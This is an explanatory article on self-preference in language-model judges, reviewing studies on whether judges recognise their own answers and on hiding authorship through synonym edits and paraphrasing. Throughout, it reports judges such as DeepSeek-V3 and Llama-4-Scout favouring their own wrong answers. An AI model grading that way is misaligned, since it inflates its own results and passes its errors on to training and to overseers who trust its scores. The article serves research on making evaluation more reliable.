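# Hiding authorship from language-model judges by synonym replacement and paraphrase

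## Self-preference in language-model judges and the idea of hiding authorship

A language-model judge, or LM judge, is a language model that grades or compares answers written by models or people. Developers use LM judges because human graders are slow and expensive. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) describes how LM judges score models on benchmarks, supply the reward signal for training new models, and steer a system's choices while it works on a problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also lists self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own draft, and the oversight of AI systems in fields where expert checking is too expensive.

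In many of these settings, the judge evaluates its own writing. A comparison is a self-evaluation if the judge wrote one of the two answers, and third-party judging if it wrote neither. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers or give them higher scores. On a benchmark, this would inflate the judge's own ranking. In training, it could do more harm, since a judge that rewards its own mistakes passes them on to the next model.

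One proposed remedy for self-preference is authorship obfuscation, which means editing the answers before the judge reads them so that their author is harder to identify but their meaning stays the same. The edits range from replacing two words with synonyms to paraphrasing the whole answer. The proposal is based on the assumption that a judge favours its own answer because it recognises the answer as its own.

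### One comparison, step by step

Most of the experiments use pairwise comparison, in which the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one. Mahbub and Feng took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about English passages that average around 4,200 words. Two models each read the passage, pick one of four options and write their reasoning. The judge then receives the passage, the question and both answers, and is told to weigh the chosen option and the reasoning together.

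Suppose the judge had picked option B and a competing model had picked option C. Mahbub and Feng show the judge its own answer first and the competitor's second, and the judge replies "first". They then swap the two answers and ask again. If the judge now replies "second", it has chosen the same text both times, and the verdict counts as a vote for its own answer. If it replies "first" again, it has chosen the same position but a different text, and they discard the verdict as ambiguous. They also discard every pair in which both options are right or both are wrong, so each remaining verdict is either correct or mistaken.

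When Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) swapped the order of two news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Discarding these inconsistent verdicts has the drawback that each judge is then tested on a slightly different set of questions, because different judges are inconsistent on different questions.

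Other teams keep the inconsistent verdicts. Chen and colleagues let the judge declare a tie, and also record a tie when the two orders produce opposite winners. Panickssery and colleagues average the judge's confidence over the two orders, where confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the reply naming an answer. If a judge gives its own answer 0.9 when it appears first and 0.3 when it appears second, the average is 0.6, which looks like mild self-preference. Chen and colleagues would record a tie, and Mahbub and Feng would discard the result. Rates of self-preference from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

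### When choosing oneself is correct

A judge that often picks its own answers may do so because they are good. Suppose a hypothetical judge compares its answers with a competitor's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is right.

| | Judge chooses its own answer | Judge chooses the competitor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer is better (80 legitimate cases) | 76, correct | 4, mistaken |
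| Own answer is worse (20 harmful cases) | 14, mistaken | 6, correct |

The judge chose its own answer 90 times out of 100. This total doesn't establish bias, because a flawless judge would also choose its own answer 90 times if it had answered 90 of the questions correctly and the competitor had been right on the other ten. To distinguish the two judges, we have to look at the rows for legitimate and harmful cases separately. Choosing its own answer is an error only in the harmful cases, and this judge did so in 14 of those 20, a rate of 70%.

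Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, put the same point as a formula. They define a judge's overall bias as the rate at which it chooses itself minus the rate at which its answer really is the better one, and split the difference into two parts:

bias = (1 − A) × H − A × (1 − L)

Here A is the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer is better, H is the rate at which it chooses itself in harmful cases, and L is the rate at which it chooses itself in legitimate cases. For the invented judge this gives 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10, the 10-point gap between 90% and 80%. Because the second term is subtracted from the first, a judge can show no overall bias and still make many errors of both kinds. Among real judges in Mahbub and Feng's data, the large model DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, compared with 66% by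 the answer key, while weaker models rated themselves below their true level.

Chen and colleagues tested how much of strong models' self-preference is deserved. They had 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of the same seven competitors on three tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), factual multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Judges that performed a task better also judged it more accurately and chose themselves more often, with correlations between task performance and self-preference of 0.77 to 0.82. The largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer in 55.2% of all MATH500 comparisons. When exactly one of the two answers was right, 97.3% of its votes for itself were correct, compared with 84.1% on MMLU and 85.1% on MBPP+. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, chose itself in only 7.9% of the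 MATH500 comparisons, and barely half of those votes were deserved.

Yet in the harmful cases the same Qwen model chose its own wrong solution 86.2% of the time on MATH500 and 73.5% of the time on MMLU. Both findings can be true because a strong model seldom gets a question wrong that its competitor gets right, so even a very high error rate in those cases yields few errors overall. Because such cases are rare, the 86.2% is also based on little data. It is an average over seven competitors, and the rate was exactly 100% against five of them. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran the setup, they had only 20 wrong answers from this judge. A high rate in harmful cases also doesn't prove favouritism, since a judge that could not solve a question may also be unable to grade it. Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the self-preference measured in earlier setups to this kind of uncertainty.

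### The self-recognition hypothesis

A language-model judge could prefer its own outputs without recognising them. For example, it might favour short sentences and, for the same reason, write them. Panickssery and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation, that judges prefer their own outputs because they recognise them. By self-recognition they mean that a model, when asked, can tell its own text from text from other sources. They don't claim that the model has any notion of itself.

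The task was to summarise news articles, 1,000 from each of two collections: XSUM, where a summary is a single sentence, and CNN/DailyMail, where it is a few lines of highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small chat version of Llama 2 summarised every article, and each article also came with a human summary. The models were then shown pairs of summaries and, in separate prompts, had to say which one they had written and which one they preferred.

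GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to guessing. On a scale where 0.5 means no ability, GPT-3.5 had an average recognition score of 0.535 on XSUM and 0.481 on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 scored 0.514 and 0.505. GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, at 0.705 and 0.912. The ability to recognize its own text may not carry over to other kinds of writing. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test on short fables in which GPT-4 did worse than chance and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4.

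Three models are too few to establish a relationship, so the researchers changed the models' ability to recognise themselves and watched what happened to their preferences. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 practised picking out their own summaries on 500 articles, and the other 500 served for testing. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Some of the results for GPT-3.5 were:

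| Training of GPT-3.5 | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognising itself, XSUM articles | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognising itself, CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Choosing the longer summary, CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |

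The training did not include the question about preference, but the model's preference for its own summaries rose almost in step with its recognition of them, even on the collection it had not been trained on. Llama 2's results were less regular. After the same training on CNN/DailyMail articles, neither its recognition score nor its preference score exceeded 0.6 on either collection. The researchers also considered whether a model might recognise its summaries because they were better. If so, judges should have favoured the fine-tuned models' summaries over those of the original models, but on average the new summaries scored 0.46 against the old ones, slightly below parity.

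The last row of the table is harder to interpret because two explanations fit it. Panickssery and colleagues treat it as support for their claim, since models with unrelated training fall on the same line as the rest. But both prompts show the same two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2", so a model just trained to choose the longer text may keep choosing by length whatever the question. The two scores would then move together even if the model recognised nothing. Panickssery and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They argue that if a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, then wordiness is part of how recognition works, not a competing explanation. They describe their evidence as initial, and they had no independent ratings of which summary in each pair was better, so they could not separate harmful self-preference from legitimate self-preference.

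### Name labels and cues in the text

The judges in these tests saw no names, so whatever GPT-4 recognised was in the summaries themselves. Panickssery and colleagues then labelled each summary with its source, first correctly and then with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 under the right name to 0.32 under the wrong one, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. The names had no effect on Llama 2's preference on either dataset.

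An author's name can sway some judges, but anyone who runs an evaluation can easily leave names out. The text still contains cues to authorship, such as favourite words, sentence length and the order in which an answer makes its points. Authorship obfuscation changes the text to hide these cues.

A text can also be familiar to a model without containing any telltale phrase. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. The model assigns a probability to each piece of the text, given the pieces before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If each piece had a probability of one tenth, for example, the perplexity would be 10. Low perplexity means the text is familiar, and a model's own output tends to have low perplexity because the model built it from continuations it rated as likely.

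Programs that detect machine-written text exploit this. Mahbub and Feng explain that some of them make small changes to a text and measure how much its perplexity shifts, because a large shift suggests that the model in question wrote the original. An LM judge answering a prompt is not given a perplexity score, but its verdict might still depend on how familiar the text is, and Chen and colleagues list this as one possible mechanism of self-preference. Such a judge would favour familiar text by any author. Making its own answer less familiar would then weaken the preference even if the judge had never recognised the answer as its own, so a successful edit does not by itself confirm the self-recognition hypothesis.

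### A method from privacy research

Authorship obfuscation is older than LM judges and began as a way to protect anonymous writers. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can often identify the author of an unsigned text from habits such as how often they use "is" and "that". *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) reports accuracy above 90% among 50 candidate authors and 25% among 100,000. Hiding an internet address does not prevent this kind of identification, which particularly worries whistleblowers. Since 2000, researchers have worked on ways to disguise the writing itself.

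Wang illustrates the idea with a lawsuit in which a games company tried to identify who wrote a hostile anonymous review. The company did not analyse the reviewer's style, so Wang simulated such an analysis with 17 other writers and about 6,500 words from each. A simple classifier ranked the true author of a test passage first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. Wang then used software to translate the passage into German and back into English. This changed only a handful of words, but the true author dropped to third.

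Other methods directly alter the measurable features of style that can identify an author. Karadzhov, Mihaylova and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Being Average*, edited texts to move each measure towards the average, then added random noise. Their program performed best in a 2016 competition on hiding authorship, but such edits can be detected. Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, distinguished obfuscated texts from untouched ones with an average F1 score of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect detection, because the obfuscated texts read less smoothly, as measured by a language model.

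If a language-model judge favours an answer because it recognises the answer as its own, an edit that prevents recognition should reduce that preference. Panickssery and colleagues drew this conclusion and recommended making authorship obfuscation a standard part of prompting if self-preference proved as widespread as the bias towards answers in one position. They also proposed paraphrasing a model's text to test their hypothesis. Mahbub and Feng took up the idea, starting by replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms.

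A stylometrist needs thousands of words of reference text from each suspect, while a language-model judge needs none to recognise its own writing. Edits that hide authorship from a judge must also preserve quality more closely. A whistleblower can accept slightly clumsier prose in exchange for anonymity, but a judge grades the text, so a clumsier answer may lose votes because it is worse. A drop in self-preference after an edit therefore supports the remedy only if the edit did not change the answer's quality.

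## Replacing two words in the judge's own answer

Mahbub and Feng first tested replacing two words in the judge's own answer while leaving the rest of the comparison unchanged. They used the QuALITY reading questions, which have an answer key that makes it possible to tell whether a changed verdict is a correction or a new mistake.

### The questions and the judges

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to produce the reading questions in *QuALITY*. The writers, most of whom had a background in literature or teaching, read each passage in full and wrote ten questions about it, with four options each. Other readers then worked through the passages without a time limit, and the researchers kept a question only if most of these readers agreed on the answer and thought the question clear. A further group had 45 seconds per question to skim or search the passage, and most of this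 group chose a wrong option on half of the questions. Picking the option that shares the most words with the passage gives 26.6% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

Mahbub and Feng used the 2,086 questions in the validation set, which cover 115 texts. About three quarters of the questions concern stories, mostly science fiction. The answer key probably contains a few errors. When Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions from the collection to new readers, the majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time, though some of the mismatches will be the readers' own mistakes. Where the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as wrong. A strong judge makes few real mistakes, so questions with a wrong key would make up a larger share of its harmful cases than of the whole set.

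The judges were two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three larger ones, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered every question and then judged its own answers against those of the other four. This gave 8,344 possible comparisons per judge. Mahbub and Feng then removed the pairs without exactly one right answer and the verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

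The judge is prompted to pick the correct answer from the two, so a low score in harmful cases may only mean that it misread the passage twice. DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge than Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurate than either Llama-4 model in the harmful cases. Mahbub and Feng interpret this as DeepSeek-V3 sticking more firmly to its own reasoning. They find harmful self-preference only in the three larger models. When Roytburg and colleagues re-tested three of the five judges on the same questions, using other models' wrong answers as a control, only Llama-4-Scout still favoured its own wrong answers.

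Editing the judge's answer provides better evidence than a raw score because the edit changes the answer's wording but not the option it picks. If a judge responded only to the option, replacing two words with synonyms should not change its verdict.

### Recognition and preference in the same comparisons

Before editing any answers, Mahbub and Feng checked whether recognition and preference were correlated. In a separate prompt, they showed each judge the two answers again and asked which one it had written. Across 6,669 harmful cases, the correlation between claiming an answer and choosing it as correct was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.65). If judges picked their own answer half the time in each prompt, this correlation would mean that they claimed and chose the same answer in about 82% of cases.

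This fits the self-recognition hypothesis, but also other explanations. Each answer names an option, so a judge could identify its own answer by working out which option it would have picked. It would then give the same reply to both prompts without relying on style. The coefficient also pools judges of very different ability. If large models tend to both recognise and choose their own answers, while small models do neither, pooling them produces a correlation even when the two replies are unrelated within each model.

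An intervention can separate these possibilities better than a correlation can. Mahbub and Feng tried to make it harder for judges to recognise their own answers, to see whether self-preference would also fall. Panickssery and colleagues had done the reverse, training models to recognise themselves better.

### Why two words might be enough

The idea of using a very small edit came from programs that detect machine-written text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) started from the hypothesis that slightly rewording a passage written by a language model usually lowers the probability that model assigns to it. This is because the model's own text is near a local peak in the model's probabilities, so almost any change lowers the probability. Rewording human text, which is not near such a peak, can raise or lower it.

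Their detector turns this into a number. It hides random two-word stretches of the passage until 15% of the words are gone and has another model, T5, fill the gaps. After doing this up to 100 times, it computes

d = log p(original) − average of log p(reworded versions)

where p is the probability that the suspected source model assigns to the whole text. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives a passage a log probability of −40 and the reworded versions average −46. Then d is 6, and the model probably wrote the passage. If another passage scores −60 and its reworded versions also average −60, d is 0 and the author was probably a person. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), which presents a later detector that Mahbub and Feng also cite, sums up these steps as perturb, score and compare. On news articles from five models, DetectGPT ranked a machine-written article above a human-written one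 with an average probability of 0.97.

Mahbub and Feng reasoned that a judge's recognition of its own text might be equally sensitive to small changes. If the judge recognizes an answer by its familiar wording, replacing two words with synonyms could move the answer off its peak, and a human reader would hardly notice.

This is only an analogy, since a detector calculates the probability of many versions of a text, whereas a judge reads one version and replies with a "1" or a "2". Mahbub and Feng also did not test whether a judge's replies depend on perplexity. Detectors can also work on edited text. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced growing portions of machine-written articles with text from T5, the probability of a correct ranking stayed above 0.8 even with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. A small edit lowers the probability that a model assigns to its own text, but the text usually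 remains distinguishable from a human's. By analogy, replacing two words with synonyms should weaken a judge's recognition of its own answer without removing it.

### The edit, step by step

*Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025), a set of slides on the project, shows one of the answers. The model picked option B and gave a 22-word reason, which was that the text mentions characters navigating "through the alien cosmos by sighting alien stars", and that this corresponds to option B.

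Mahbub and Feng edit such an answer by giving it to Llama-3.3-70B together with the question. They chose a model outside the pool of five judges to avoid a bias towards any of them, although it belongs to the same family as three of them. They prompt it to pick two words to replace and a synonym for each, without changing the meaning of the answer. It must not pick stop words, such as "the" and "of", or words that appear in the question, since replacing question words could make the answer seem less relevant. The published prompt is muddled on this last rule and, taken literally, excludes the words that the question does *not* contain.

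In Feng's example, Llama-3.3-70B might change "navigate" to "steer" and "sighting" to "spotting" (these synonyms are invented for illustration). The answer would still be option B, for the same reason, and the competitor's answer would not change. Two words out of 22 is 9% of the text, less than the 15% that DetectGPT masks.

The judge then compares the edited answer with the competitor's in both orders, and in a separate prompt it again has to say which of the two it wrote. Mahbub and Feng read edited answers themselves and could not tell which words were new. Even with both versions side by side, they could not tell which was the original. They left tuning the number of replaced words to later work.

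### Fewer mistakes and slightly less recognition

The edit reduced self-recognition among the five original judges in the harmful cases, especially for the stronger models. Accuracy in those cases rose consistently (paired t-test, p < 0.01). Mahbub and Feng then added four judges from other families and had each compare its answers with those of the original five models.

| Judge | Accuracy in harmful cases: before | after | Self-recognition overall: before | after |
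|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.78% | 33.52% | 8.28% | 7.11% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.84% | 32.18% | 66.99% | 65.89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.28% | 31.43% | 76.23% | 72.94% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% | 63.94% | 46.17% | 42.84% |

Replacing two words made all four judges more accurate in the harmful cases, but it removed only 4% to 9% of their mistaken votes, depending on the judge. Mistral-Small chose its own wrong answer in 73% of these cases before the edit and in 66% after it, and Kimi-K2 went from 71% to 68%.

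Some of the gain may also come from the rule that inconsistent verdicts don't count. If the edit makes a judge less certain, it may no longer choose its own wrong answer in both orders. That verdict is then excluded and accuracy rises, even though the judge never consistently chose the competitor's answer. For Mistral-Small, about a quarter of the mistaken verdicts would have to drop out to account for the whole gain, so this effect is unlikely to be the full explanation.

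The recognition scores fit the proposed mechanism less well. Kimi-K2's score fell by 1.1 points and Mistral-Small's by 1.2, while their accuracy in harmful cases rose by 3.3 and 6.7 points. These changes are not strictly comparable, because the recognition scores are overall figures and the accuracy scores cover only harmful cases. Still, if a judge abandons a wrong answer because it no longer recognizes the answer as its own, one would expect a larger drop in recognition.

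Mistral-Small is especially hard to explain. Its recognition score was 8%, when guessing between two answers would give 50%, yet it chose its own wrong answers more often than any of the other three added judges and gained the most from the edit. GLM-4.5-Air, which scored close to 50%, chose its own wrong answers far less often. Four judges are too few to show how recognition relates to preference across models, but these four do not show the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

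### Checking that the edit did no damage

An inexact synonym can make a sentence clumsy or a detail from the passage less clear. Mahbub and Feng checked for this in several ways.

As their main control, the researchers gave the same pairs of answers, including the edited versions, to judges that had written neither answer. If an edit damages an answer, these judges should favor it less too, whereas a loss of recognition should affect only the judge that wrote it. As an invented example, if an edit lowered support for an answer by 6 points when its author was the judge and by 1 point when another model was, about 1 point could be due to lower quality, and the other 5 would depend on who is judging. In the experiment, every judge's preferences changed significantly more when its own answers were edited than when other models' answers were.

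This is the best evidence that the edit has an effect specific to the author. It is also what we would expect from the work on detectors, since Mitchell and colleagues found that their method worked best when the same model wrote and scored the text. But the control does not show that the judge *recognised* the original answer, since a judge that simply favours familiar text would react the same way.

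In self-evaluation, one of the two answers also always contains the option that the judge itself picked, whereas in third-party judging the judge may have picked either option or neither. This difference alone might make judges easier to sway in one situation than in the other, and Mahbub and Feng did not match the cases on it.

Mahbub and Feng also had OpenAI's model o3, as a stand-in for human raters, compare the original answers directly with the edited ones. Its ratings showed little effect on quality. They then hired 30 people through the freelancing platform Upwork to compare 500 pairs of original and edited answers without knowing which was which. Five people rated each pair, and the resulting 2,500 judgments showed no detectable preference for either version.

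A test of this size could miss a small difference. If all 2,500 judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way, but it is wider because five people rated each pair. However, the comparison was demanding because the raters saw two versions of the same answer, which only a clumsy word would distinguish, while the judge compares answers that pick different options. Any loss of quality too small for the raters to detect is therefore unlikely to have changed many of the judge's verdicts.

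### Four words, misspellings and complete rewriting

Mahbub and Feng compared the two-word edit with replacing four words, introducing spelling mistakes, and running the answer through TAROT, a program built to protect human authors. For each method, they divided the average change in preference in self-evaluation by the average change in third-party judging. They argue that a higher ratio marks a better method, because the edit affects the verdict of the model that wrote the answer more than the verdicts of other judges.

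*TAROT* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2024) shows why a comparison with third-party judges is necessary. The researchers trained a small language model to rewrite whole texts, rewarding it for hiding the author and for staying close to the original meaning. They tested it on film reviews by ten people, using one classifier to identify the author and another to tell whether the review was positive.

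| Version of the film reviews | Classifier names the right author | Classifier gets the opinion right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.78% | 73.51% |
| Synonyms from a dictionary | 94.52% | 70.38% |
| TAROT, the version that hides authors best | 34.74% | 57.14% |

TAROT hid authorship far better than synonyms did, but it also changed the meaning of the text. One reviewer wrote that good acting and the content of the story "kept it going". TAROT's version praised the story for its action, personality and humour, which the reviewer had not mentioned. In a reading test, an invented detail like this can make a correct explanation false, and any judge that has read the passage could notice it. The dictionary tool, meanwhile, changed "kept it going" to "kept it sledding". Llama-3.3-70B has an advantage over the dictionary tool because it sees the whole answer when it chooses a synonym.

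The table also suggests that replacing a few words with synonyms does little to hide authorship from an attacker who has many samples of the author's writing. Loiseau and colleagues trained their classifier on hundreds of reviews per author, averaging 364 words each. In Mahbub and Feng's test, the judge gets a short explanation and no labelled samples of its own writing, so a small edit removes a larger share of the evidence it can use.

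A high ratio can be misleading if both changes are small. An edit that shifts self-evaluation by 2 points and third-party judging by 0.2 has a ratio of 10, while an edit that shifts them by 12 and 4 has a ratio of 3. The second edit does more damage to the answers, but the difference between its two effects is 8 points, compared with 1.8 for the first. Someone who wants to reduce errors in practice would need to know the size of the effect as well as the ratio.

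### What happens when the judge was right

So far the edit has applied only to harmful cases, in which the judge should vote for the competitor's answer over its own. In practice, nobody knows in advance which cases those are, because identifying them takes an answer key, which would make the judge unnecessary. The edit therefore has to apply to every answer the judge wrote, including the correct ones, for which a vote for the competitor is a new mistake.

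In an appendix, Mahbub and Feng applied the same two-word edits to the legitimate cases and calculated how each judge's accuracy changed across both kinds of case combined.

| Judge | Change in overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.35 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.26 |
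| Llama-4-Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Six of the nine judges improved, and Mahbub and Feng conclude that the edit preserves legitimate self-preference. The average gain was 0.8 points, but it falls to 0.2 without Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick, two of the three models in which Mahbub and Feng had found harmful self-preference, had the largest losses. The edit made these two judges less accurate overall, even though it improved their accuracy in the harmful cases.

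For example, suppose the judge's own answer is the right one in 660 of 1,000 pairs, matching DeepSeek-V3's true win rate of 66%. Suppose also that the edit makes the judge 5 percentage points more accurate in harmful cases and 5 points less accurate in legitimate ones. Both 5-point changes are invented.

| | Pairs | Change in accuracy | Change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 340 | +5 points | +17 |
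| Legitimate cases | 660 | −5 points | −33 |
| All cases | 1,000 | −1.6 points | −16 |

The judge loses more than it gains because it was right more often than it was wrong. In general, if A is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is better, g the gain in harmful cases and l the loss in legitimate ones, then

change in overall accuracy = (1 − A) × g − A × l

For a judge with A = 0.66, the gain in harmful cases has to be almost twice the loss in legitimate cases to break even. For a weak judge, right in only 400 of 1,000 pairs, the same 5-point changes would add 30 correct verdicts and remove 20. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B benefited so much. Any edit that pushes a weak judge towards the competitor's answers will tend to improve its accuracy, because the competitor is usually right.

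DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in harmful cases did not fall, so its whole drop of 2.80 points must come from legitimate cases. This means the edit did not preserve the judge's legitimate self-preference. If legitimate cases made up 66% of the pairs, the formula implies that accuracy in them fell by roughly 4.2 points or more.

The results for Kimi-K2 are odd in a different way. Its accuracy rose by 3.3 points in the harmful cases and by 2.3 points overall. If its own answer was the better one in at least about 30% of the pairs, and the mix of cases stayed the same, its accuracy in the legitimate cases must have risen too. Kimi-K2 would then have voted more often for its own correct answers after the edit, and the same reasoning applies to GPT-OSS-20B. Losing the ability to recognise an answer should not make a judge favour it more, so the rise probably had another cause, such as chance or a change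 in which verdicts counted as consistent.

In the illustration, the edit leads the judge to choose its own answers 50 fewer times, 17 in harmful cases and 33 in legitimate ones. If it chose itself 730 times before the edit, as DeepSeek-V3's own estimate of its win rate would suggest, it now does so 680 times. Its overall bias, the difference between how often it chooses itself and how often it should, falls from 7 points to 2. By that measure the edit looks like a success, even though the judge now makes 16 more mistakes.

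A strong judge can benefit from favouring its own answer, since that answer is usually right. Removing the preference is an improvement only if the judge then relies more on the passage and the reasoning. If its votes simply become less certain, it loses some correct verdicts along with the mistaken ones. The overall scores suggest that the outcome varies by judge.

Mahbub and Feng contrast their edit with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it judges. They write that steering reversed legitimate verdicts at rates from "0.47% to 0.93%", but *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures as fractions. Its four steering methods therefore reversed between 47% and 93% of the legitimate verdicts of a single judge, Llama-3.1-8B, on news summaries. The best of them also reversed 97% of the judge's biased verdicts.

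### Editing only one of the answers

To apply the two-word edit, someone has to know which answer the judge wrote. This is easy on a benchmark, where the organisers collect the answers themselves, but harder when the judge receives text of unknown origin. Anyone who knows the author can instead use another model as the judge, which is the first remedy Mahbub and Feng recommend. They also suggest a majority vote among several judges. The edit is therefore most useful when the answer's author is known but no other model is suitable as a judge, for instance because none is accurate enough.

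Editing only one answer also treats the models unequally. If a synonym makes an answer even slightly worse, only the judge's model is disadvantaged, and on a leaderboard this would happen in every comparison that model takes part in. Editing both answers would avoid this and wouldn't require knowing who wrote which. The reasoning behind DetectGPT suggests that it might work, because the same edit should make the judge's own text lose more familiarity than the competitor's. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not test this version. In their next experiment, they left the judge's answer alone and had the judge paraphrase the competitor's.

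## Letting the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer

Replacing two words removes only some of the cues to who wrote an answer. Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove all the stylistic cues by giving both answers the same style. In what they call judge paraphrasing, the judge rewords the competitor's answer without changing its meaning, then compares the result with its own answer. They reasoned that if judges recognise their own answers by style, paraphrasing should make recognition harder and reduce self-preference more than the synonym edit had.

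The paper describes judge paraphrasing as an extension of the synonym edit, but the two differ in more than the amount of rewording. In the synonym edit, an outside model changes the judge's answer, whereas in judge paraphrasing the judge changes its competitor's answer. If the two edits have different effects, any of these differences could be the reason.

### One question, edited both ways

In an invented example, the question is why Mara, the keeper in a story set in a lighthouse, puts out the lamp. The judge wrongly answers that she wants to save oil, while its competitor correctly answers that she wants to mislead smugglers.

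| Version | Judge's answer (wrong) | Competitor's answer (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | To save oil. The passage notes that only two barrels remain, which indicates that Mara needs to conserve fuel. | To mislead the smugglers. Right after spotting a boat with no flag, Mara tells her brother that "a dark rock steers no one". |
| Two-word edit | To save oil. The passage mentions that only two barrels remain, which shows that Mara needs to conserve fuel. | Unchanged |
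| Judge paraphrasing | Unchanged | To mislead the smugglers. The passage notes that Mara talks to her brother about darkness after seeing a boat, which indicates that she wants to mislead the smugglers. |

The synonym edit changes two of the judge's verbs but leaves its sentence pattern in place. After the judge paraphrases its competitor's answer, both answers follow that pattern, so a judge relying on style alone would have to guess which answer was its own. But the answers still defend different options, one of which the judge picked when it first answered the question.

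The paraphrase in the table also omits that the boat has no flag and reduces Mara's remark to a mention of darkness, although these details were the competitor's best evidence. A more careful paraphrase could have kept both and still matched the judge's style. Mahbub and Feng asked the judges to preserve the meaning, but the prompts in their appendix do not include the one for paraphrasing. Because they asked for only a short explanation with each answer, losing one detail could remove most of the argument.

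### More recognition and more mistakes

Judge paraphrasing had the opposite of the intended effect. Self-recognition rose, and the judges became less accurate in the harmful cases, choosing their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng chart the results for each judge but describe only the direction of the change in the text, and they report no significance test like the one for the synonym edit. They single out DeepSeek-V3, whose harmful self-preference fell after the synonym edit but rose after paraphrasing.

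Mahbub and Feng's descriptions differ on how far the bias rose. In the abstract of the published paper, they write that self-preference "recovers", which could mean that it only returned to its original level. In an earlier workshop abstract, they wrote that paraphrasing "can reverse the effect" of the synonym edit. But in the body of the paper, they write that it "exacerbates harmful self-preference". The judge's own answer keeps its original wording in this experiment, so the natural baseline is the judge's accuracy on the unedited pair. Accuracy below that baseline means that the bias rose above its original level.

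The rise in self-recognition after paraphrasing does not necessarily mean that the judge got better at recognising its own text. The judge has now worded both answers, so style no longer helps much in telling them apart, and the score mostly measures whether the judge would pick the same option again. A score can also rise while staying below chance. For example, a judge that went from naming the right answer in 30% of cases to 45% would have moved closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

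### Shared belief

Mahbub and Feng attribute the result to what they call shared belief. A judge may prefer an answer because its style resembles the judge's own, or because the judge agrees with what it says. They argue that once paraphrasing has removed the differences in style, the preference comes mainly from agreement. In the lighthouse example, the judge has already read the story and concluded that Mara wanted to save oil. When it rereads the story to judge the answers, it is likely to reach the same conclusion and choose the answer that matches.

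There is independent evidence that a judge can favour text it agrees with, even when it wrote neither text. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) presents 27,756 persuasive arguments that take different sides on matters of opinion, harmful claims and misinformation. Models told to judge only the rhetoric still gave higher scores to bare assertions that fitted their training than to well-argued cases for the other side. The researchers attribute 88% of the failures they analysed to ratings inflated by the model's beliefs, and found the same weakness when models graded essays and judged debates.

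The Conversational AI Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gives an example from this work. One model rated the sentence "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" 6 out of 7 for persuasiveness and praised its use of evidence, though the sentence contains none. The model rated the opposite claim five points lower, while human raters gave both sentences 1 out of 7. With one of the prompts, Llama-3.1-8B scored denials of harmful claims 1.68 points higher on average than the claims themselves, and Qwen2.5-7B scored them 1.05 points higher. Mahbub and Feng's experiments also used both models as judges.

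This makes shared belief plausible, although a model's view on bleach is probably much firmer than its view on why a character in a story put out a lamp. The two tasks also differ in what counts as a mistake, since a judge has to form its own opinion to decide which answer is correct but should ignore its opinion of a claim when judging rhetoric.

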